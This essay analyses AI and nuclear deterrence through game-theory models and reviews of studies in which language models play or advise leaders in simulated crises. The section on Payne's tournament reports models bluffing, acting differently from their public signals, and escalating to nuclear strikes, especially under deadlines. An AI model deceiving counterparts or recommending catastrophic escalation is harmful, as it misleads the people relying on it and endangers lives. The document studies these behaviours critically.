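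The evidence is weakest on actual systems. Much of what Saalman collects describes what AI could add to a weapon. For example, better pattern recognition would help China's DF-26 missile hit moving ships, but that doesn't show that the missile has it. The American Minuteman III missile has sophisticated guidance but does not learn or adapt. Published accounts also contain mistakes. Nazir and Imtiaz cite Saalman's paper when they credit China with AI for managing warships and evaluating threats, but the paper lists both uses under India.

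The clearest contrast is between Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear weapon, and the American B-21 bomber. When Russia announced Poseidon in 2018, the United States had already rejected an uncrewed option for the B-21, and it did not reverse that choice in response. This looks like the game's pairing of a secure country with an insecure one, where only one side adopts AI. But this is one case, and nobody outside Russia can be sure how much AI Poseidon contains.

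### When AI reads another country's signals

Zatsepina adds that similar software might have different effects in different countries because governments do not all mean the same thing by deterrence. She argues that AI systems built around one idea of deterrence may misread a rival that follows another.

Her main case is Russia. The Russian term usually translated as "strategic deterrence" is *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, but *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Western deterrence relies chiefly on the fear of what would happen after an attack. *Sderzhivanie* also includes active steps to restrain an opponent beforehand, in peacetime as well as in war. It combines nuclear threats with conventional missiles, diplomacy and information operations. Under its 2024 nuclear policy document, Russia also aims to keep an adversary uncertain about the "scale, time and place"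 of retaliation.

A related Russian idea is reflexive control, which means shaping the information an opponent receives so that the opponent's own reasoning leads to the choice Russia wants. The aim is to make that choice seem like the opponent's own idea rather than to threaten consequences if it acts, so reflexive control requires a close understanding of how the opponent thinks.

Western analysts have misread Russian strategy without using AI. Some assumed that Russia wanted low-yield nuclear weapons because the United States had few to match them and would face an impossible choice. The specialists Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, whom Zatsepina cites, found no such reasoning in Russian military doctrine. They think Russian strategists expect the United States to show restraint because it has less at stake in a war near Russia's borders.

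In an invented example, a Western program makes this kind of mistake when Russia moves its mobile launchers out of their bases during a crisis. The program starts with a 2% chance that Russia is about to attack. It uses an 80% chance that Russia would move the launchers before an attack and a 5% chance that it would move them otherwise. From these numbers, it calculates that an attack is about 25% likely. But if Russia often moves launchers to restrain an opponent, say in 40% of crises when it has no plan to attack, the correct figure is about 4%. In the earlier attack game with a first-strike advantage of 0.35, a state would strike if it thought an attack was more than 17% likely, so the wrong assumption about doctrine would be enough to start the war.

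The software in this example worked as its designers intended, and Zatsepina is mainly concerned with this kind of inadvertent escalation. She thinks AI makes such mistakes worse because it leaves less time for reflection, cannot always explain its conclusions and may seem more objective than a human adviser. A program could also make the opposite mistake and interpret a rival's restraint as weakness.

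Reflexive control would add deliberate manipulation. If Russian planners knew what data a rival's program relied on, they could try to supply misleading data, but the rival might react very differently from the way they wanted. Such data might resemble a recording that Nazir and Imtiaz describe. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, AI-generated audio spread online in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. Any program that monitored social media for signs of an alert would have had to detect that the audio was fake.

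Zatsepina's conceptual study analyses Russian doctrine, official statements and other scholars' work, and makes no claim about how Russia's nuclear forces use AI. It shows how a misreading could happen, but not how often it would, or whether a program would do worse than the human analysts who already make these mistakes.

One reason for optimism is that a program's assumptions can be easier to find and correct than a general's. In the example, an analyst could replace the 5% with 40%, or run the program under several theories of Russian behaviour and show leaders how far the results differ. Zatsepina accepts that AI could in theory help leaders understand an adversary, but thinks the benefits depend on transparency and trust that rivals lack. That seems too strong for this use. A Western government would not need Russia's cooperation to build the meaning of *sderzhivanie* into its own software,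 though it would still have to guess how closely Russian leaders follow their doctrine.

### Why countries may end up alike

Competition could erase many of these national differences, because states that fear falling behind tend to copy their rivals. Zatsepina herself reports that Russian leaders describe Western military AI as a threat and stress the need to catch up, much as Soviet leaders once promised to "catch up and overtake" the United States. Saalman found that Chinese technical papers study American military AI closely while Chinese institutions pursue similar capabilities. If most nuclear states are intermediate, their doctrines matter less than what their rivals do, and they will either all adopt AI or all refrain.

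A 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which Saalman summarises, argued that American tracking technology could weaken the credibility of Chinese and Russian retaliation without destroying it, and that the resulting arms race might force countries to deploy AI systems they knew to be unsafe. But the report also listed other responses, including hardened silos, deception and attacks on the enemy's sensors, so it did not treat copying the United States as China's only option.

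Uncertainty makes copying more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise. A government that cannot measure its rival's progress may assume the worst. In the game, this raises its estimate of the probability that the rival will adopt, and an intermediate state adopts first if that estimate is above 50%.

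Mutual vulnerability could also make countries act alike, but by keeping them all cautious whatever their doctrine or regime, as Waltz would expect. To see when this would hold, let *r* be the amount that the danger of adopting AI subtracts from a state's payoff, which has been 2 so far. A state that adopts alone gets *g* − *r*, and if both adopt, each gets −(*r* + 1).

| Cost of the danger, *r* | Secure state | Intermediate state | Insecure state |
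|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Always adopts | Always adopts | Always adopts |
| Between 1 and 3 | Never adopts | Copies its rival | Always adopts |
| Above 3 | Never adopts | Never adopts | Never adopts |

Countries make different choices about adopting AI only in the middle row. If the AI is safe enough, every country adopts it, and if it is dangerous enough, none do, whatever their doctrine or the state of their forces.

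This may explain why the public evidence looks so mixed. Using AI to maintain warheads or manufacture missiles carries little risk of starting a war, and both the United States and India appear to do it. Letting AI make the launch decision probably belongs in the bottom row, because leaders have long resisted giving up control of nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* likewise considers fully autonomous nuclear systems "not terribly likely". Horowitz notes that militaries want weapons that work, and that doubts about testing already slow the adoption of AI in the American armed forces. Countries are most likely to differ on the uses between these extremes, in early warning, decision support and uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons.

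Even under mutual vulnerability, governments can place the same system in different rows. If nuclear war is counted as a loss of 1,000, an *r* of 2 represents an added 0.2% chance of war. A government that put the added chance at 0.05% would have an *r* of 0.5 and would adopt the system even if its forces were secure. One that put it at 0.4% would refrain even if its forces were insecure. Leaders who agree on how terrible a nuclear war would be can still disagree about such small probabilities, which nobody can measure in advance.

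Overconfidence is therefore dangerous even for secure states. If two secure states believe that *r* is 0.5 when it is really 2, both adopt and each ends up with −3. Horowitz expects the risk to be greatest when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy an algorithm but researchers have not yet solved its safety problems. Accidents become less likely if the technology improves very quickly, and militaries will not deploy it if progress is very slow.

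States also have less reason to copy a rival if its AI works less well than they fear. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from AI far more intelligent than people. If he is right, *d* is low and most states have no need to copy anyone. But governments act on what they believe *d* to be, and Rendall and colleagues accept that a mistaken fear of a first strike could also be dangerous.

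### What a third nuclear power changes

The game so far has had two players, but most nuclear states have more than one rival. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count 12,187 warheads in January 2026, divided very unevenly among nine countries. China had 620, up from 600 a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems*. Nazir and Imtiaz cite a 2025 warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the two-sided nuclear order is giving way to a more volatile three-sided one.

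Parity is impossible among three states if each wants as many weapons as its two rivals combined. If each has 1,000 warheads, each is 1,000 short. If one builds 1,000 more to close its gap, each of the others is 2,000 short. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are all modernising their arsenals to address gaps they perceive in their deterrents. Waltz would answer that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack.

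Even by that standard, a third power makes a difference. Suppose state A has 300 launchers, states B and C have 400 warheads each, and it takes two warheads to destroy a launcher. B alone can destroy at most 200 launchers, which leaves A with 100. If B and C attack together, they have enough warheads to destroy all 300. But if B fires all its warheads at A, it has none left to deter C. A third power therefore weakens A's deterrent if B and C would cooperate, but gives each of them a reason to hold back if they distrust each other. AI could affect this balance if one rival shared its tracking data with the other.

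In the adoption game, a third player makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a state whose rivals include at least one adopter gets the same payoffs as it would in the two-player game if its only rival adopted. Three intermediate states can still all refrain or all adopt. But such a state facing one rival adopts only if it thinks that rival is more than 50% likely to adopt, while one facing two rivals that decide independently adopts if it thinks each is more than about 29% likely to. If two intermediate states have been refraining and an insecure third state joins the game, all three adopt.

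The third state may respond even if it is not the target of the new system. Surveillance software that the United States built to follow Russian launchers could probably be trained to follow Chinese ones, and the Tsinghua report describes American tracking technology as a worry for both Russia and China. China might then respond to a decision that the United States made about Russia.

Asia's nuclear rivalries form a chain: China watches the United States and India, India watches China and Pakistan, and Pakistan watches mainly India. Outlook Business' *India's nuclear arsenal expands, 12 warheads deployed for first time* reports that China increasingly drives India's nuclear modernisation, while Pakistan remains a key factor. If China, India and Pakistan were all intermediate and the United States adopted a risky system, China could follow, then India, then Pakistan, even though the United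 States and Pakistan are not nuclear rivals.

The pressure to adopt AI could also start with Pakistan. If Pakistan were insecure, as Horowitz thinks it might be, it would adopt first, India would copy Pakistan, and China would copy India. A secure India would stop this in either direction. For example, if India were confident enough in its second strike to ignore what China adopted, Pakistan would have no Indian system to copy. The submarines and mobile missiles that protect India's retaliatory force could therefore affect how much risk Pakistan takes with AI, though Pakistan might find them threatening.

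## How different AI models act in simulated nuclear crises

Governments that use AI for the same tasks may buy it from different developers. If the leading language models all gave similar advice in a nuclear crisis, countries with different doctrines might come to act alike, making a single outcome for deterrence more plausible. Researchers have begun to test whether models behave alike by having them play or advise national leaders in simulated crises. They have found clear differences between models, but the country a model advises and the rules of the game can matter more than which model is used.

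### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads and a small army, and the other had 347 warheads and a huge army.

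On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose an action and a public signal of what it intended to do. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides chose simultaneously and saw each other's signal and action only after the turn. The models picked from 30 actions described in words, without the numbers Payne used to rank them.

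| Value | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Non-nuclear pressure, from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, demonstrations and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of a strategic nuclear strike |
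| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and other population centres |

The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Any action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushed it up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. The win figures in the table leave out those games.

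| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Appearances reaching 450 or above | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Appearances reaching 850 or above | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Appearances reaching 1,000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but when it chose an action between 200 and 500, it went beyond its signal 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this pattern in their record of past turns but did not adjust to it. Gemini departed from its signals at every level. GPT-5.2 was usually honest, and in games without a deadline it was also restrained, which its opponents exploited.

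The same scenario could therefore end very differently. In a crisis over the loyalty of allies, a game between Claude and Gemini reached 850 and ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for the full 40 turns and never went above 125, the lowest nuclear step. But two copies of Claude, in a scenario about a rising power, took only seven turns to reach a decisive threat against cities. Having the same model on both sides could therefore make a crisis calmer or more dangerous, depending on the model. (Each of these results comes from a single game, so some of the difference may be luck.)

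### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline beyond the 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 in games without a deadline to 200 in games with one, while the averages for Claude and Gemini hardly changed. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one.

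GPT-5.2's opponents did not anticipate this change. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude wrote that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A government that judged a rival's AI by its conduct in slow crises could make the same mistake.

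Payne accepts that the tournament cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the stories around them, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in another, "all options must be considered". But he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the "total annihilation" scenario, when he did not enforce the deadline. This suggests that the deadline had some effect of its own.

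Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. On this view, the training makes a model slower to escalate but does not rule escalation out. He cannot test this without access to OpenAI's training data, but an earlier wargame offers some support. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), all five models in that game escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and the most escalatory was the only one that had not had this kind of training.

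### How often nuclear threats worked

Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe their next move. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported this as the rate after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but the 268 actions also include alerts and threats. For actions at 450 or above, the rate was 18%, though an appendix that breaks the responses down by model gives 14% (4 out of 28). Opponents de-escalated after 27% of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", close to the 25% for all nuclear-level actions.

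When models de-escalated, they only chose a less aggressive action than before. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The most accommodating action any model chose was returning to the positions held before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of all actions.

These figures are weak evidence about deterrence. Payne does not say how often opponents de-escalated after non-nuclear actions, so there is nothing to compare the 25% with. Every game also began in a crisis with one side assigned as the aggressor, so the games mostly show how hard it was to make an opponent retreat when retreating meant losing territory.

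### What the 95% figure counts

Accounts differ on what the tournament's best-known figure, 95%, measures. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) applies it to nuclear signalling in the headline, but also quotes Payne applying it to the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Singer (2026) wrote in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time".

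Payne's paper uses the 95% figure for two different things. In 95% of games, or 20 of 21, both sides made at least a nuclear signal, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In 95% of games, at least one side took an action at 450 or above, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. That band includes the threats at 850 and 950, so the number of games with an actual strike could be slightly lower.

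Both figures are shares of games, not of decisions. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 32 choices in total. If each choice had a hypothetical, independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 97% of games would include at least one. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, even the most aggressive model chose actions at 450 or above no more than 11% of the time.

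The same essay criticises the accident rule. Accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and they happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. They also caused two of the three full nuclear wars, by raising GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000. Payne acknowledges this, but still includes both in GPT-5.2's totals and at one point describes the model as willing to go that far. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, in one game.

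### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A tournament of 21 games cannot show how stable a model's behaviour is. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) has far more data but does not simulate the back-and-forth of a crisis. The team, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 short scenarios, with 76 on escalation and 25 each on arms control, stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to acquire nuclear weapons. They varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then put each prompt to eight models five times, with the answer options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

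In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. The main measure is the nuclear-option rate, the share of answers in which the model picks a nuclear threat or strike.

| Model (developer) | Nuclear-option rate | Nuclear strike | No escalation | Prompts with the same answer all five times |
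|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | 8% | 0.7% | 55% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 10% | 0.7% | 40% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 10% | 0% | 46% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 13% | 1.9% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 15% | Below 0.01% | 36% | 47% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 16% | 0.9% | 45% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 20% | 0.8% | 38% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu AI) | 23% | 1.0% | 32% | 31% |

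In 27 of the 28 pairs of models, the two models gave significantly different answers on escalation. Chinese models had both the lowest rate and the two highest, so the developer's country does not explain the pattern. A single scale from cautious to aggressive does not explain it either. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation and also the most likely to recommend a nuclear strike. Claude had one of the lower nuclear-option rates, but it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

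Models from different developers differed most over how far to escalate in a crisis and were much more alike on other questions. Ten pairs of models differed significantly on arms control, five on stopping other countries' nuclear programmes, and none on whether a state without nuclear weapons should acquire them. Every model advised against acquiring them at least 98.9% of the time.

### The same model in different countries

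Each model's advice also changed with the country it was advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, the average nuclear-option rate across all eight models was 10% for the United States, 12% for China, 17% for Russia, 20% for Pakistan and 31% for North Korea. Even if every government used GLM, they would get very different advice, because its rate was 13% for the United States and 55% for North Korea. That gap is much larger than the one between the most and least aggressive models overall.

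These differences may not be a flaw. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a good adviser might take that into account. In a small sample of answers, models did reason from real policies. A quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences bias, since that would require a neutral standard. But if a model learned about North Korea mainly from foreign commentary, it could recommend threats that North Korean leaders would not have considered.

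Prompt wording mattered less. Some prompts included one sentence saying that the state's survival was at risk and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together, the two sentences raised the nuclear-option rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and had no clear effect on the other five models. The language a model reasons in may also matter. In work by R. Touchent that the benchmark cites, some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

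Models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of runs on a question. An official who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and could show a leader only that answer. More consistent models aren't necessarily safer, since Gemini was the most consistent and also recommended nuclear strikes most often.

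### Models or rules?

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It recommended a nuclear strike in fewer than one in 10,000 benchmark answers, but in Payne's tournament it took an action at 450 or above in every game with a deadline. The first figure is a share of single answers and the second is a share of whole games, but that difference cannot explain such a large gap. In the benchmark, the model gives one piece of advice and no score is kept, whereas in Payne's game it could win by escalating.

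Payne's rules also favoured crossing the nuclear threshold. A threat against cities gained little territory unless one side had already used a nuclear weapon. A large enough one-sided strike won the game before the victim could reply, so the attacker did not have to fear a second strike, even though the models were told that both countries' forces had at least a moderate chance of survival. In the theory discussed earlier, even cautious states may attack when they do not have to fear a second strike.

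A later test described in War on the Rocks supports this explanation. The models kept choosing peaceful ways out until the experimenters changed the game. The article concludes that escalation depends on a game's objectives and not on the model, but that conclusion rests on three cases with a few runs each. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) instead attributes escalation to the training text, because it contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation.

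The rules of a simulation probably determine how much a model gains by escalating, and models probably differ in how readily they respond to that incentive. Payne's three models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain the results. Training text alone can't either, because GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two studies.

Tests of newer models have the same problem with rules. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) ran 54 matches of a strategy game between 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Nuclear launches decided 85% of the matches. But launches were secret, and a player who launched alone won immediately, so the victim could never retaliate. Ricci attributes the result largely to these rules and does not regard it as a failure of deterrence. The matches were also too few and too unevenly spread to rank the models.

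### Role-play and comparisons with people

Another objection is that the models were acting out a part. Payne's instructions described the leader of one country as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait", it may have been following that description, and Claude wrote something similar when it played the same leader. Payne replies that every model played both countries and kept its own pattern of behavior in each role. He adds that if the models had been imitating Cold War history, all three should have followed it, and the Cold War ended without a nuclear strike.

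The models also had nothing to lose, and Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, while a model may reason about nuclear war without anything like it. People in experiments don't face a real nuclear war either, so the best check would be to give people and models the same scenarios. Jensen and colleagues have not done this, partly because experts disagree so much that the comparison would need a wide range of them. They cite a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models and national security experts played the same US-China wargame. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', but the game had no nuclear options.

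RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* offers a less direct comparison. In it, Leo Keay argues that abstract games like Payne's give limited insight into real crises. He ran hundreds of simulations of more concrete crises, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Countries tended to turn to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, not when their survival was at stake. Nuclear use was usually limited, and most simulations ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players, but he had also given the model lessons from wargames, which may partly explain the agreement.

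### From models to states

The most basic objection is that no government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Singer argues that none will, because leaders, especially authoritarian ones, want to keep that decision for themselves. He cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

Payne agrees that models should not make such decisions, as do Jensen and colleagues. But they reply that models may still shape the assessments and options that leaders see, which also worries Shanahan. Singer doubts that leaders would follow a model's advice against their own judgement, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that leaders' staff sometimes might.

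If advice did affect decisions, the differences between models could matter. Suppose, very crudely, that a rival always follows its model's advice and that the nuclear-option rate is the chance that it attacks. In the earlier attack game with a first-strike advantage of 0.35, a government strikes if it thinks an attack is more than 17% likely. It would wait if it knew its rival used ERNIE (8%) but strike if it knew the rival used GLM (23%). If it thought all eight models equally likely, it would estimate the chance at 14% and wait, even if the rival was using GLM. The real danger would be much smaller than these rates suggest, because the models recommended threats far more often than strikes.

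A government that knew which model its rival used would still know little about the advice the rival receives. Jensen and colleagues point out that a deployed system, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently from the model they tested. A military could also train a model further on its own doctrine, or replace it with a new version during a crisis. The people who read the model's answers would then decide which ones to pass on.

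## What countries gain and lose by revealing their AI

A government could reveal its AI to a rival by publishing a policy, inviting observers or announcing a test. Whether this makes war less likely depends on what it changes. It may change payoffs, or the rival's beliefs about hidden facts, such as how well the government's software finds submarines. Or it may change only what the rival expects the government to choose to do. That can be enough to keep the peace in a game with multiple equilibria, but not when war is the only equilibrium.

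### Promises that any state would make

In the attack game with a first-strike advantage of 0.2, a state that plans to attack gets 0.3 if its rival waits and 0.1 if its rival attacks too. It therefore wants the rival to wait and will promise peace just as a peaceful state would, so the rival learns nothing from the promise.

A state can make itself more believable by giving something up. Baliga and Sjöström cite a 1997 model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which a state that wants only security can show that it does by holding back in a way that a more aggressive state would have to give up too much to match.

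Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country can give up the satellites it uses to track a rival's mobile launchers. A peaceful country loses 0.05 by doing so, while an aggressor that needs the satellites for a first strike loses 0.3. Either gains 0.2 if the rival calms down in response. The peaceful country therefore gives up its satellites and the aggressor keeps them, so the rival can tell the two countries apart. If the aggressor's loss were only 0.15, both would give up their satellites and the rival would learn nothing.

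Showing restraint can prevent a strike even if aggressors sometimes imitate it. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 30% chance that it faces an aggressor, and will strike if it thinks an attack is more than 17% likely, as in the attack game with a first-strike advantage of 0.35. If aggressors imitate the restraint 20% of the time, seeing it lowers the rival's estimate to 8%, and the rival waits. If they imitate it 60% of the time, the estimate falls only to 20%, and the rival strikes.

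A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches is a weak signal by this standard, at least from the United States. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American official Chris McGuire argues that full automation would add a lot of risk for very little benefit, because American officers can be relied on to carry out a launch order. The United States would therefore be giving up something it never wanted, which reveals little about its intentions. McGuire thinks Russia has an automated system, Perimeter, because its leaders do not trust their people to use the weapons. Dismantling it would be a stronger signal, but Russia also has more reason to refuse.

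### How cheap talk can still help

Cheap talk is communication that commits nobody to anything and doesn't itself change what either side stands to gain or lose. Baliga and Sjöström proved in 2004 that it can still help countries avoid an arms race. If few enough countries would build a weapon whatever their rival did, there is an equilibrium with cheap talk in which the chance of an arms race is close to zero, even though one would be certain without it.

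The weapon-building game from the discussion of the Hobbesian trap shows how this can work. As before, costs of building range evenly from 0 to 1, and a country loses 1.1 if only its rival has the weapon and gains 0.01 if only it does. Now let each country send either a friendly or a wary message before deciding. One equilibrium looks like this:

| Cost of building | Share of countries | Message | Decision |
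|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 20% | Friendly | Always builds |
| 0.20 to 0.24 | 4% | Wary | Builds unless the rival is also wary |
| Above 0.24 | 76% | Friendly | Builds only if the rival is wary |

Countries with low costs lie by sending a friendly message, because it makes the rival less likely to build. A country with a cost of 0.22 sends a wary message because it would rather have a predictable arms race than trust a possible liar. If it sent a friendly message and did not build, its expected loss would be about 0.23, compared with 0.21 after a wary message. When both countries send wary messages, they can safely hold back, since liars never send them.

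In 58% of pairings, neither country builds, compared with 0% when they cannot talk. If a country gained only 0.001 from being the only one with the weapon, the figure would be 82%. But in another equilibrium, everyone ignores the messages and builds. Cheap talk therefore turns a game with one equilibrium into a game with several, and Baliga and Sjöström caution that in general only a binding peace treaty can avoid the trap of everyone building.

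The example also depends on some countries being willing to sound wary. Public statements about nuclear AI are nearly all reassuring, so it is hard to learn much from any one of them. Private talks between officials may work better if they let a government admit it is worried.

### When doubt deters and when it provokes

A state may also gain by revealing nothing. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), Baliga and Sjöström model a large power facing a small one that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. They argue that doubt about whether the small power has these weapons can substitute for having them, which gives it less reason to build them.

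The earlier figures for a disarming strike give a similar result. Striking a waiting rival was worth 10 − 105*p*, where *p* is the chance that the rival retaliates. Suppose a small nuclear state depends on AI to hide its launchers and can retaliate only if the software works. If the attacker thinks there is a 20% chance that it works, a strike is worth −11, so the attacker holds back. Compulsory inspections would remove that protection from every state whose software did not work.

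If the attacker thinks there is only a 5% chance that the target has working software, a strike is worth about 5, and doubt no longer deters the attacker. A state with working software then has a reason to prove that it works, and an attacker may conclude that any state that stays silent is defenceless.

Doubt about a state's first-strike capability has the opposite effect, because it can provoke an attack on that state. If a rival sees a 20% chance that the state can and will disarm it, that is above the 17% threshold for striking first, even though the same amount of doubt protects the state in the other case. A government may not be able to choose which doubt it creates, because a program that recognises launchers in satellite images can also help the government test its own camouflage.

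### Why governments hide both strong and weak AI

A government may have as good a reason to hide strong AI as to hide weak AI. In the earlier example of 100 launchers, a recognition program had an 80% chance of working against the whole force, which gave the attacker a 72% chance of destroying every launcher. If the attacker demonstrated the program and the defender changed its camouflage, the program's chance of working might fall to 20%, which would reduce the attacker's chance of destroying every launcher to 18%.

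A defender can also lose an advantage by revealing it. Suppose its software for hiding its nuclear forces works, but proving this would show the attacker how to beat it. The proof would cut the chance of retaliation to 5% and destroy the deterrent. Strong and weak states may therefore both stay silent, so a rival cannot assume that a silent state is weak.

Disclosure can also show an enemy where to attack. A rival that knows which sensor feeds a warning program can tell which signals to fake. In war games that Schneider and colleagues ran with 580 players, those who feared that their own nuclear command system was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons, though some turned to pre-delegation or automation. The greater danger came from players who knew of a weakness on the other side and exploited it. The games concerned cyberattacks, not AI, but they are evidence that more knowledge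 does not always make a crisis safer.

### A war game with the rival's AI hidden

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more direct test from 2023. The researchers recruited 29 players with at least ten years of experience in national security and randomly assigned them to two groups. Everyone played the leaders of Green, a nuclear state whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple. Green and Purple both had a second-strike capability. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI, which was roughly equal to Green's. The other group knew that Purple had AI but not how good it was or how Purple used it.

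In the first round, each player picked three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing about 20 of Orange's personnel and four Green advisers. In the third, Purple launched widespread conventional strikes that hit Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites, and it threatened to use nuclear weapons.

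| | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 choices at level 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Round 1 choices at level 3 | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) |
| Preferred targets in later rounds | Decision systems | Weapons |
| Response in round 3 | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional strikes |
| Assessed risk of nuclear escalation | No significant difference | No significant difference |

When players did not know how good Purple's AI was, they used more mid-level moves to test its abilities and resolve. They also wanted more diplomatic contact, and more reconnaissance to find out what Purple had. Some worried that Purple would see the extra reconnaissance as a threat and send forces in response. In the third round, the uninformed players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", and their stronger response was the only statistically significant difference that CSIS reports.

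This fits the theory fairly well. When both sides have secure second-strike forces, each does best by not using nuclear weapons, whatever it believes about the other, so hidden AI should make little difference to nuclear use. Conventional fighting has no such safeguard. The game cannot show whether hidden AI would be equally harmless if players doubted that their nuclear forces would survive.

The sample was also very small, with about 15 players in each group. An experiment of that size will usually detect a difference only if it is about as large as the typical spread between individual players. Finding no significant difference in nuclear risk is therefore weak evidence that there was none. The report's claim that AI "does not pose risks on its own" goes well beyond this evidence.

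The positive results need caution too. CSIS reports about six statistical comparisons between the groups. If hidden AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one looking significant would be about one in four. The 36% and 60% figures come from about 77 choices, ten fewer than 29 players would make if each picked three. If the choices were independent, a gap that large would arise by luck about 3% of the time, but each player made several choices and discussed them with others in the same room. Level 3 was also one of six levels the researchers could have singled out.

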